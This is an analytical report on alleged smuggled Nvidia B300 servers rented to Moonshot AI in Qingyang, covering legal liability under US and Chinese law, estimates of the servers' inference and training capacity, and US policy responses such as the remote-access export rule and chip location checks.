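US export rules don't bind a Chinese court, and breaching them doesn't void a contract under Chinese law. Article 153 of China's Civil Code invalidates contracts that violate mandatory provisions of laws and administrative regulations, meaning Chinese ones. Lingmeixin could presumably sue Moonshot for unpaid rent, and the bank could enforce its claim on the servers, even if BIS objected.

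If the deal broke Chinese law, it most likely did so when the servers were imported. Beijing has blocked Blackwell imports largely through instructions to customs officers and large technology companies, so it is hard to point to a published law that bans the B300. Those instructions cover imports and companies' buying plans, and don't obviously make it an offence to own or rent a server that is already in the country.

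Smuggling is an offence in China regardless of the chip. Servers generally enter the country free of tariffs, but the importer owes 13 percent value-added tax. On 32 servers at the American price of $550,000 each, the tax would be about $2.3 million, far above the amount at which evasion becomes a crime. Declaring the servers as something else to get them past customs would also be an offence. The record of the Malaysian shipment to Shanghai Kezhan would raise this question, because its written description didn't match its product code.

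The further a party is from the smuggling, the less likely it is to be liable. Article 155 of China's Criminal Law treats someone who buys smuggled goods directly from the smuggler as a smuggler too, if the amount is large. That could apply to the drinks merchant, or to Lingmeixin if the merchant was the importer. To be liable, a later buyer would have to know that the goods were the proceeds of a crime. A renter is further removed still, so Moonshot would have committed a customs offence only in unusual circumstances.

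China also limits foreign chips in state-funded data centres. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

Whether the limit covers a site in Qingyang depends on who paid for the data centre, not on the city's status as a national hub. A privately funded data centre in the hub would fall outside the limit, and a loan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank, which is privately owned, isn't state funding. But local governments in the western hubs do support data centres, and a site that took such money might fall under the limit. Nobody can check without the site's name. Even if the limit applied, the likely result would be an order to the operator to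 remove the servers, with no penalty for the customer.

In practice, the authorities seem to tolerate the trade inside China. Dealers in Shenzhen quoted B300 prices to foreign reporters, and in Shanghai a leasing firm owned by a government agency accepted a Blackwell server as collateral and recorded it. Lingmeixin's bank did much the same. People who believed they were handling contraband would probably have been more discreet. This is evidence of how officials behave, though, and they could change their minds.

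China treats renting out servers in a data centre as a telecommunications business that needs a licence, which Lingmeixin, a drone distributor, may not have. It could avoid the requirement if it only leased out the equipment and a licensed operator provided the service.

Lingmeixin would face the most serious liability under Chinese law if Moonshot is right that it had nothing to do with the deal. If Lingmeixin forged a contract or a company seal to obtain 200 million yuan, it committed a serious crime against the bank, and Moonshot would be a victim. If the contract was real, the August paperwork may have been entirely lawful in China.

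The table leaves aside the strength of each case. "With knowledge" means knowledge of a US violation in the wide sense described above.

| Party | Possible breach | Fact still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First seller, unknown | US: direct shipment to China without a licence, or a sale abroad with knowledge of the diversion | First buyer, delivery address and what the seller knew |
| Importer, unknown | US: export or re-export without a licence. China: smuggling or a false declaration | Name, customs declaration and any licence |
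| Drinks merchant | US: sale with knowledge, perhaps an unlicensed transfer. China: buying from a smuggler | Its supplier, and whether it was the importer |
| Lingmeixin | US: buying and renting out with knowledge, perhaps an unlicensed transfer. China: no telecoms permit, or fraud if it forged the contract | What the seller told it about the servers' origin, its permits and the original contract |
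| Data-centre operator, unknown | US: storing or servicing with knowledge. China: foreign chips in a state-funded site | Name, funding and what its staff knew |
| Beijing Zhongguancun Bank | US: financing with knowledge | The customs papers and invoices in its loan file |
| Moonshot | US: ordering or using with knowledge. China: probably none | A genuine contract, usage logs and any questions it asked about a licence |

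## Measuring what the servers could do for Moonshot

The deal's practical importance depends on how much computing power it gave Moonshot. Press accounts of the filings give the number of servers but not the number of chips, so the total of 256 chips is based on the standard eight per server. That assumption is fairly safe, because the servers sold for the full market price and half-empty ones would probably have sold for less.

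The table uses the memory and speeds on Nvidia's data sheets, again counting only dense speeds. vLLM (2026), the project behind a popular program for running AI models, also lists the memory of one B300 as 288 gigabytes.

| | One chip | One server | 32 servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 288 gigabytes | 2.3 terabytes | 74 terabytes |
| 16-bit speed | 2.25 petaflops | 18 petaflops | 576 petaflops |
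| 8-bit speed | 4.5 petaflops | 36 petaflops | 1,152 petaflops |
| 4-bit speed | 13.5 petaflops | 108 petaflops | 3,456 petaflops |

### How many copies of Kimi K3 would fit

To answer users quickly, a model has to fit in the chips' own memory. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which one B300 server can hold. At 8 bits, they take up 2.8 terabytes, so each copy of the model would need two servers.

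Moonshot released K3 mostly in the 4-bit form. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many blocks of parameters that uses only a few of them at a time. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, these expert blocks have 4-bit weights and the rest of the model has higher precision. The download is therefore somewhat larger than the simple estimate. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives its size as 1.56 terabytes.

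One copy per server makes 32 copies. Nobody could run the 47 copies you get by dividing the total memory by 1.56 terabytes, because even three copies across two servers would need 4.68 terabytes, and two servers have only 4.6. A running model also needs memory for its users' conversations.

Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) found in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that K3 fits on one B300 server but not on one with B200s, the earlier Blackwell chips, which have less memory. That gives a company serving K3 a reason to prefer B300s.

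A working service might not use 32 separate copies of K3. Moonshot recommends running the model on groups of 64 or more closely linked chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. A setup guide for the model lists a minimum of eight GB300 chips and recommends several servers for real traffic. The Qingyang servers could work in such groups if the data centre has a fast network between them, but it isn't known whether it does.

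### How many people the servers could serve

Much of the memory left after loading K3 goes to a cache that stores what the model has already read of each conversation. Chen and colleagues put its capacity on one B300 server at 3.25 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They replayed recorded sessions of an AI coding assistant, which are unusually long. In the median turn (one request and its reply), the model read 142,000 tokens and wrote 444, and the median session had 65 turns.

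The server's output rose until it was handling about eight sessions at once. Beyond that, the cache could no longer hold every session's data, and the model had to process the same text again. At that rate, 32 servers could handle about 256 sessions at once.

Later measurements allow an estimate for a whole day. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports that in tests from 11 to 16 August, K3 processed 6,083 tokens a second per B300 while each user received 50 a second. The 6,083 appears to include the tokens that K3 reads, which in coding sessions outnumber those it writes by about 300 to one. Dividing it by 50, which gives about 120 people per chip, would therefore probably overstate how many people a chip can serve.

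A better calculation goes through the number of turns:

1. At 6,083 tokens a second each, 256 chips process about 1.56 million tokens a second.
2. A typical turn has about 142,400 tokens, so the servers complete 11 turns a second, or about 940,000 a day.
3. At 65 turns a session, that makes roughly 14,500 coding sessions a day.

This estimate assumes that the servers are always full and uses the median turn in place of the average, so it is accurate only to within a factor of two or three. It is consistent with the cache limit, though. Writing 444 tokens at 50 a second takes about nine seconds, so at 11 turns a second the servers would be writing about 100 replies at any moment. The rest of the 256 sessions would be waiting, or K3 would be processing their input.

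Ordinary chat is much lighter work. The closest available test used older, smaller Kimi models, K2.5 to K2.7. With 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request, SemiAnalysis measured 3,504 tokens a second per B300, again with 50 a second for each user. If a ninth of those tokens are output, 256 chips could generate about 2,000 replies at once. K3 uses about 3.25 times as many parameters for each token. If K3's speed fell in proportion, the same chips could generate about 600 replies at once, or 2.6 million a day. That is enough for about 130,000 people a day if each asks ten questions and the servers run at half their maximum load.

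Better software could raise these numbers. codepointer calculates in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that K3's cache grows by about 27 kilobytes per token. At that rate, 3.25 million tokens need only 90 of the roughly 740 gigabytes the server has to spare, probably because each of the eight chips keeps its own copy of the cache. For a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, vLLM offers a more compact cache and a way to divide it among the chips, so the same servers could probably hold many more conversations.

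### The subscription pause

On 19 July, three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it was short of computing power. Its president, Yutong Zhang, has said the company knew it lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune (2026). Lingmeixin and its bank signed their contracts 16 days after the pause began. The timing is consistent with Moonshot looking for capacity to serve its users, but the press accounts give no reason why it would have wanted these servers.

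Moonshot hasn't said how many customers it turned away, so it is unclear how much of the shortage 32 servers could have relieved. Its sales give a rough idea of scale. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. If 95 percent of the input comes from the cache, the theoretical rate Chen and colleagues give for their coding sessions, a typical turn earns about 7 cents.

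At full load all year, the servers would therefore bring in about $24 million, or 8 percent of the $300 million in annualized revenue that Moonshot had reached by July. That would help a company that is turning customers away, but it would be a small part of its business. The rental would also be commercially plausible. On a three-year contract, the receivable in the filings comes to about $17 million a year, which Moonshot could cover by keeping the servers busy about three quarters of the time. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so the real income could be quite different.

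### Training a model like K3

One can estimate the work of training a model with a standard formula:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The active parameters are those that the model uses for each token. Each one takes part in a multiplication and an addition when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per active parameter, which makes about six in all.

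K3 has 104 billion active parameters. Nvidia's page for the model lists the amount of training text as undisclosed, so the best guide to the number of training tokens is K3's predecessor, K2. K2 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). By the formula, that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The calculation for the Qingyang servers rests on these assumptions:

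- There are 256 chips, all working on a single training run.
- They calculate in 16-bit numbers, at 2.25 petaflops each.
- They achieve 40 percent of that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another.
- They run for 30 days a month without a breakdown.

The result is about 6 × 10²³ operations a month. The table shows how long it would take to train K3 on three possible amounts of text. The last amount assumes Moonshot increased the text in proportion to the active parameters.

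| Training tokens | Operations | Time on 256 B300s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15.5 trillion, as for K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 16 months |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 31 months |
| 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 52 months |

Training in 8-bit numbers could at best halve these times. But the formula leaves out the later stages of training, in which K3 practised tasks by trial and error, and some of the computing needed to handle long texts. It also covers only the final run. Epoch AI, a research group, compared Chinese developers' spending on computing with the cost of training their published models and found that final runs account for a minority of computing for research and development.

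So 256 chips are far too few to train a new flagship on a competitive schedule, but they could still do useful research. Moonshot first tested K3's main attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to earlier ones, in Kimi Linear, a small model with 3 billion active parameters. The Qingyang servers could train a model of that size on 5 trillion tokens in less than five days.

The servers could even repeat K2's training, which would take five months by the formula. Neurohive reports that K2's design needs about 2.5 times as many operations as K3's to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. If K3's advantage held at this scale, the servers could use its design to match K2 in about two months. K2 was Moonshot's flagship in July 2025, a year before the deal, so 32 servers may now be enough to reproduce what was then the company's best work.

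The servers could also help with trial-and-error training, because much of that work is inference. The model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and the model learns from the score. According to Neurohive, the simulated computers on which Moonshot's K3 practised could spend up to 98 percent of their time waiting for the model to respond. Servers in Qingyang could generate the attempts while chips elsewhere updated the model.

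### Why these servers did not train K3

The B300 contracts date from August, after the July headlines about the chips used for Kimi K3. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, published on 23 July, was about the White House's accusation, and Tom's Hardware also reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on Blackwell chips. Readers may assume that the rented B300s are those chips and mistake the November report for proof of the earlier story, especially as The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* opens by saying that Moonshot used the B300s this summer and gives the date of the contracts only afterwards.

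Any use that began with the August contract came too late for this, because Moonshot AI had launched K3 as a finished product 19 days before Lingmeixin and the bank signed the loan contracts.

Moonshot may have been using the servers under another owner before the paperwork was done, though nothing public suggests this. Even if it had used all 256 chips for the whole first half of 2026, they would have done about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, at most 37 percent of what K3 needed. To train K3 by themselves, the chips would have had to start around March 2025 at the latest, but Nvidia did not begin shipping B300s until the second half of that year.

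From August, Moonshot could have used the servers to run K3 for its users or to develop K3.1 Pro, although no source connects the servers with either use.

### Moonshot's other chips

**Alibaba.** Moonshot's largest reported source of computing power is a cluster of about 20,000 Hopper chips that it uses through Alibaba. Rooprai, relaying Bloomberg for Reuters, calls it a key part of the computing power behind the Kimi models. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s, but Alibaba denied this. According to The Next Web, Alibaba declined to say which chips they were, and their location is also unclear.

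In his July accusation, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. He gave no number and no evidence. Part of the claim has some support. Three people told The Information that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips, and a person familiar with the company confirmed to Bloomberg that Moonshot could access them through Southeast Asia. That person didn't say whether Moonshot rented or bought them.

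Moonshot also held talks this year about renting Blackwell chips in European data centres, according to a CNBC report relayed by Infobae. One source mentioned groups of 8,000 or more chips. Two said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that the company also asked about training. No source reported a deal.

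**Indonesia.** According to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, the $150 million agreement that Moonshot dropped in November was also for Blackwell chips. Press accounts don't give the number of chips. SemiAnalysis' figures for K3 imply that a B300 costs a large cloud company about $2.20 an hour, and at that rate $150 million would pay for about 2,600 chips for three years. A Chinese customer would probably have paid a higher rate and received fewer chips.

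The table compares these sources with the Qingyang servers. For speed it uses 16-bit calculations, the kind assumed in the training estimate.

| Source | Status | Number of chips | Multiple of Qingyang's chips | Multiple of Qingyang's speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qingyang | In loan filings that Moonshot disputes | 256, if each server has eight | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Reported, with the type of chip in dispute | About 20,000 | 78 | 34, or 5 if they are H20s |
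| Thailand | Alleged by the White House | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Europe | Talks, no deal reported | 8,000 or more | 31 or more | 31 or more |
| Indonesia | Reportedly dropped | Perhaps 2,600 or fewer | 10 or fewer | 10 or fewer |

How much the Qingyang servers would add depends heavily on which chips Alibaba has, which is in dispute. An H100 or H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a little under half as many as a B300. The H20, a slower Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China, performs about 148 trillion. The Qingyang servers would add almost 20 percent to the cluster's calculating speed if Alibaba's denial is accurate and its 20,000 chips are H20s, but only 3 percent if they are H100s or H200s.

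The Alibaba cluster has much more capacity for inference in either case, because the speed of writing a reply depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second, half as much as a B300, so even 20,000 H20s could read about 39 times as much data per second as the Qingyang servers. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes running K3 on two servers with eight H200s each. If Alibaba's chips are H200s, its cluster could therefore hold 1,250 copies of the model, also about 39 times as many as the 32 that the Qingyang servers could hold.

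The same arithmetic weakens the claim that Moonshot needed banned Blackwell chips to build K3. At 40 percent of their top speed, 20,000 H100s or H200s could do the main training in about two weeks if K3 used as much text as K2, or about a month and a half if it used 50 trillion tokens. The same number of H20s would need between three and ten months. The three people who spoke to The Information say that Moonshot did use Blackwells, and extra chips would have left it more time for experiments, but K3's existence is not in itself evidence that Moonshot had them.

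### Kimi K4, and what many such deals would mean

Two people cited by The Information said Moonshot was already discussing Kimi K4, which would be significantly larger than K3, and was looking for more Blackwell chips to prepare for it. K4's size isn't public. If it had twice K3's active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the Qingyang servers almost three years. Moonshot could use the servers for tests and practice runs, but it would have to train K4 mainly on other chips.

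If Moonshot had ten rentals of this size, it would have 2,560 chips, enough to do K3's main training in about seven weeks on the lowest estimate. Thirty-four rentals would match the calculating speed of 20,000 H100s. The servers would need to be in one place, or have very good connections, to work well on a single training run. For inference, they could be scattered across China, because each server can hold its own copy of K3.

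A single contract in August could have been a stopgap during a shortage, but a series of them would suggest that Moonshot was building up a supply of restricted chips inside China, beyond the reach of American rules on foreign data centres.

No source shows that Moonshot has other deals like this. Business Today describes loans for which other Chinese companies pledged Blackwell machines, but nothing reported about those loans mentions Moonshot as a customer. The lack of other filings naming Moonshot is only weak evidence that it has no other deals, because the registry can be searched by borrower but not by customer. Moonshot could also rent from owners who bought their servers without a loan.

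## Choosing a response to servers already in China

The US government can't inspect a data centre in Qingyang and has no practical way to seize 32 servers there. It can only pressure people and companies that need American technology or fear American courts. Most of its tools would therefore have been more useful before the August deal.

### Prosecuting the exporter

American prosecutors can charge whoever unlawfully shipped or sold the servers, once they know who that was. They have already brought such a case against Super Micro's co-founder and two others. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is also investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed.

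A prosecution punishes the people who broke the rule and leaves lawful buyers alone. It could also bring out the serial numbers and sales records that reporters lack. But the traders along the way may have shared about $47 million, since 32 servers would have cost $17.6 million at the American price of $550,000 each, and the filings value them at $64.8 million. Any traders who live in mainland China, which has no extradition treaty with the US, could expect to keep their share. A conviction might discourage later shipments, but it would not shut down the servers already in Gansu.

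### The Entity List and the case of Megaspeed

BIS puts foreign organisations on the Entity List when it believes they act against US national security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them items subject to US export rules then needs a licence, which BIS generally refuses, as Mondaq's *BIS Significantly Expands Restricted Parties Through A New "50 Percent" Rule* (2025) explains. A listing doesn't freeze a company's money or cut it off from the dollar, which the Treasury can do through separate, harsher sanctions.

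The US government listed Megaspeed late, in November 2026, 17 months after its main supplier, Nvidia, had stopped selling to it. Megaspeed started in 2023 and quickly became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Business Today. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he first heard in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Megaspeed later resisted Nvidia's attempts to look at some of the chips in its data centres, and Nvidia ended sales in June 2025, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

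The stated reason was a significant risk that Megaspeed was involved in diversion. That is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. It lets BIS act before it can prove a case, but a company can also lose access to American technology on suspicion.

BIS does not appear to have added Moonshot, Lingmeixin or Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to the Entity List by early December, and there is no report of Treasury sanctions against them. The Entity List is public, so readers can check their current status by name.

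A listing would affect the three very differently:

- Lingmeixin bought from a Beijing drinks merchant. Sellers who ignored the licence rule for B300s would probably ignore a listing too, and the owners could start again under another name.
- Moonshot already can't import advanced Nvidia chips without a licence. A listing would extend the requirement to ordinary American hardware and software, and would make foreign suppliers more nervous about dealing with it. It would not by itself stop Moonshot from logging in to servers in Qingyang.
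- A bank normally has more to fear from Treasury sanctions than from the Entity List, because it needs other banks to deal with it. But sanctioning a Chinese bank over one loan of $30 million would be a serious escalation, especially when the bank's knowledge is so uncertain.

BIS tried to address the problem of new company names in September 2025, when it automatically extended listings to any firm at least half owned by listed entities. It suspended this rule two months later. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) gives 10 November 2026 as the date for its return. Even in force, the rule would not cover a new company owned directly by the people who own a listed one.

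### Withholding support and spare parts

Nvidia says it provides no service or replacements to the companies in the August purchase. This policy needs no new law, and it becomes more effective as the servers age. One faulty chip can disable a whole server until someone replaces the chip, and an owner without a warranty has to find a new one on the grey market.

But with 32 identical servers, Lingmeixin could take parts from one to repair the others and lose only 3 percent of its capacity. It could also send a faulty part abroad through a company that Nvidia doesn't suspect, and Nvidia would need the serial numbers to notice. The lack of support didn't prevent the deal either. Buyers of smuggled servers expect to get none, and in August they were still paying several times the American price.

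### Checking where a chip is

A location check uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. It could work like this:

1. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The computer confirms the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and measures the delay.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives within five milliseconds of the request, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. If Lingmeixin's servers had first gone to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur, chips that stayed there could answer a computer in the city almost at once, while a reply from Qingyang, about 3,700 kilometres away, would take at least 37 milliseconds.

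The check can prove that a chip is near, but not that it is far away, because a slow network also delays the reply. A missing reply is ambiguous too, since the owner may have disconnected the machine for ordinary security reasons. An exporter can therefore use the check to decide which customers to visit. In this deal, it could have alerted the exporter when 256 chips stopped responding from where their first buyer was supposed to keep them. Now that the servers are in Gansu, it would at best confirm what the loan filings already indicate, and only if the owner let the chips respond.

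Huang presented Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence technology to the Senate as a way to detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. If the technology is optional for customers, smugglers will leave it off. It could still help honest data centres show that they have kept their chips, which would narrow the search to the data centres that can't.

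The Chip Security Act, a bill before both houses of Congress, would make such checks compulsory. The version introduced in the Senate in 2025 would require a location check on advanced chips before export and require exporters to tell BIS if they learned of a diversion. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objects to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warns that they could undermine trust in American chips abroad. The objection is stronger against features that could disable a chip than against a timing check, which needs little more than a key and a clock. But foreign customers may not care about the difference if they suspect that Washington wants to track their computers.

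### The rule on remote access

On 16 November, six days after Bloomberg's report, BIS released a rule called *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule is 132 pages long, so BIS probably began writing it before the Moonshot story appeared. It took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The rule requires suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that the data centre receiving them gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. This is the same measure used for the 4,800-point single-chip threshold, added up over all the chips. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 223 B300s are enough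 to exceed the limit.

A data centre can therefore rent at most 27 standard B300 servers to Chinese companies without reaching the limit. Moonshot's 32 servers would score 13.8 million, or 15 percent over the limit. The Indonesian deal that Moonshot reportedly dropped would have scored almost 12 times the limit if it covered 2,600 chips.

Splitting a large order between sites that work as one system doesn't help, because the rule counts linked data centres together. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but not those that generate new content, as Kimi does.

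The rule's wording covers data centres in "any destination worldwide" except the US, so it includes a data centre in Qingyang that rents 256 B300s to a Beijing company. In practice the rule changes nothing there, because shipping the servers to China already required a licence. BIS presents the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding that requirement through third countries.

Data centres that already provide this much computing have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. The operator in Qingyang could in theory apply, but that would draw attention to servers that almost certainly arrived unlawfully. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes the penalty for missing the deadline as "future export restrictions", which would do little to deter someone who buys through the grey market.

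The rule matters a great deal for data centres in third countries, because it can apply to chips that a data centre imported lawfully years ago if the operator later starts renting them to Chinese customers. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips for a data centre if a Chinese company was to use more than half of its computing power. On that reading, Tencent's arrangement in Osaka, where it reportedly had the use of most of the chips, could have needed a licence, although the chips' owner said the Commerce Department had approved it.

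Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. The agency had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and it had supported a bill to give it that authority. A court might ask why BIS needed the bill if it already had the authority.

The rule may also make deals like the one in Qingyang more attractive. The article in National Law Review raises the question of why anyone would have smuggled chips into China while Chinese companies could apparently rent them lawfully in nearby countries. If they can no longer do so, smuggled servers become more valuable. Traders in Shenzhen were asking more for a B300 server in late November than in October, but the price had been rising for months, so the rule may not be the cause.

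### Checking buyers in third countries

The same rule requires sellers to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide these, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

Shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports must name the parties and their parents, the destination, the product and the quantity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

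These checks might have prevented the August deal if the servers first went to a shell company in Malaysia. They would have been less useful if the servers came through Taiwan, as 74 other B300 servers allegedly did, because Taiwan isn't one of the five countries. Paper checks also reveal little about a buyer that runs a real data centre and quietly resells some of its machines. Megaspeed was a large, approved customer, and Nvidia became suspicious only when it wanted to see the chips.

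Host governments can check things that a seller can't. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Because 256 busy B300s draw about 280 kilowatts, a data centre that has imported that many but uses far less power should have to explain where they are. The US can press other governments to require the same disclosures, since the BIS rule allows import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

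Checks on buyers abroad, combined with location checks, would have been the most likely of these tools to stop the servers before they reached Qingyang. The burden of these checks falls mostly on lawful buyers, who have to reveal their customers and wait for licences.

### The bills in Congress

None of the main bills on AI chips had become law by early December. Li (2026) reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in January. The Senate has not passed it. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to start again.

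The annual defence bill offers members of Congress a quicker way to pass chip measures. Congress passes the bill almost every year, so members try to attach measures that might not get a vote of their own. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, as saying that Huang lobbied successfully against chip provisions in last year's bill. Warren said on 3 December that members were working to pass such measures this year. *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) reports that she and other members had called in June for a committee vote on bills to keep advanced chips from China.

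| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the servers in Qingyang |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS clear authority over access to chips through the cloud | Passed by the House, not law | Little, since the suppliers it could reach are outside China |
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks and reports of diversion | Support in both parties, not law | None, because it concerns later exports |
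| AI Overwatch Act | Add controls on chip exports, with a role for Congress in reviewing licences | Support in both parties, not law | None, because the servers probably never had a licence |
| Chip provisions in the defence bill | Depends on which measures members manage to attach | Still under discussion | Probably none |

The Remote Access Security Act would matter most if a court struck down part of the November rule for lack of legal authority, because the Act would supply that authority. But it would not make it easier for an American agency to stop an engineer in Beijing from connecting to servers in Gansu.

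### What officials, Nvidia and Beijing have said

Nobody in the US government appears to have commented publicly on the loan filings. Michael Kratsios made his accusation against Moonshot in July, before the contracts.

At the hearing on 3 December, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Neither his opening statement nor Warren's named Moonshot. The senators concentrated on Megaspeed and on Huang's affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

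"Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Huang said at the hearing, according to WKYU. Nvidia had denied this for years. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, saying that the chips leaked out through "our customers' customers' customer", and said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology. His admission makes it easier to believe that B300s could be in Qingyang, but nothing reported from the hearing concerns those 32 servers.

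House members were no more satisfied after their own sessions with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia "probably had controls like a video game chip making company". Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on national security and export controls.

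Beijing has dismissed the spying allegations around Alice Huang as baseless, according to Indulgexpress' *Nvidia's Blackwell chips surface in China*. The government does not appear to have commented on Moonshot's contract, the bank or the edited registry entry. Its silence would be expected whether the filings are right or wrong, since it blocks Blackwell imports and would find the deal awkward to defend.

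### How much one find can prove

SemiAnalysis reached its estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips in China partly by subtracting known installations from production. If the analysts miss a lawful data centre, its chips appear to be missing. People who trade in smuggled hardware may also exaggerate.

The Qingyang servers are weak evidence for or against the estimate. Together, the filings of Sharetronic, Kezhan, Shuoyao and Lingmeixin cover only about 3,000 chips, or 1.5 percent of 200,000, if the ordinary servers hold eight chips each. One would expect to find a few such records whether smugglers had brought in 20,000 chips or 200,000.

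The filings are more informative about how the trade works. Lenders in both Beijing and Shanghai took restricted servers as collateral, which suggests an established business with its own financing rather than a few individuals smuggling chips.

### Tighter controls or more sales

Supporters of tighter controls see such finds as proof that the present ones let servers through. Scott and Warren, who disagree on most other issues, both want to close the gaps. The Moonshot filing supports part of their case. Someone moved a valuable shipment through several owners, apparently without any authority noticing, and the named customer was a company that the White House had accused two weeks earlier.

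The failure was in enforcement. A stricter licensing policy would not have helped, because BIS already presumed that it would deny a licence for B300s in China. Adding more chips to the controlled list would only extend a rule that smugglers already ignore. Inspectors, location checks and access to sales records would address the failure directly.

Huang argues that American companies must be able to compete everywhere, and that controls leave the Chinese market to foreign rivals. In the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025), he says that restrictions have not slowed China down and that Chinese buyers will not accept weakened chips, so the US should offer them "the most competitive chips we can". Some Republican senators called their discussion with him productive, while others, including John Kennedy, remained sceptical. The next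 month BIS relaxed its policy on the H200, but not on the B300.

The price of the Qingyang servers is evidence against Huang's argument. Nobody would pay 13.5 million yuan for a server that costs a quarter as much in America if Chinese chips were a good substitute or the controls made no difference. The controls evidently make good chips scarce and expensive in China, and Moonshot's own complaints about computing power support this. But the price doesn't show that the controls do more good than harm. They may still push Chinese companies to improve their own chips faster, an effect that can't be measured from one rental contract.

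Nvidia has a lot of business to lose. The Standard reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of its much cheaper RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards in October, worth over $35 billion at list prices. Selling B300s openly would also remove most of the reason to smuggle them, if Beijing allowed the imports. But it would give Moonshot and its competitors far more than 256 chips, so it makes sense only if those companies having the chips isn't much of a concern.

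### What the filings mean for Moonshot's Hong Kong listing

Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. Its application is confidential, so outsiders will probably first see how it describes its computing supply in the near-final prospectus, which applicants publish after the exchange's listing committee has heard their case.

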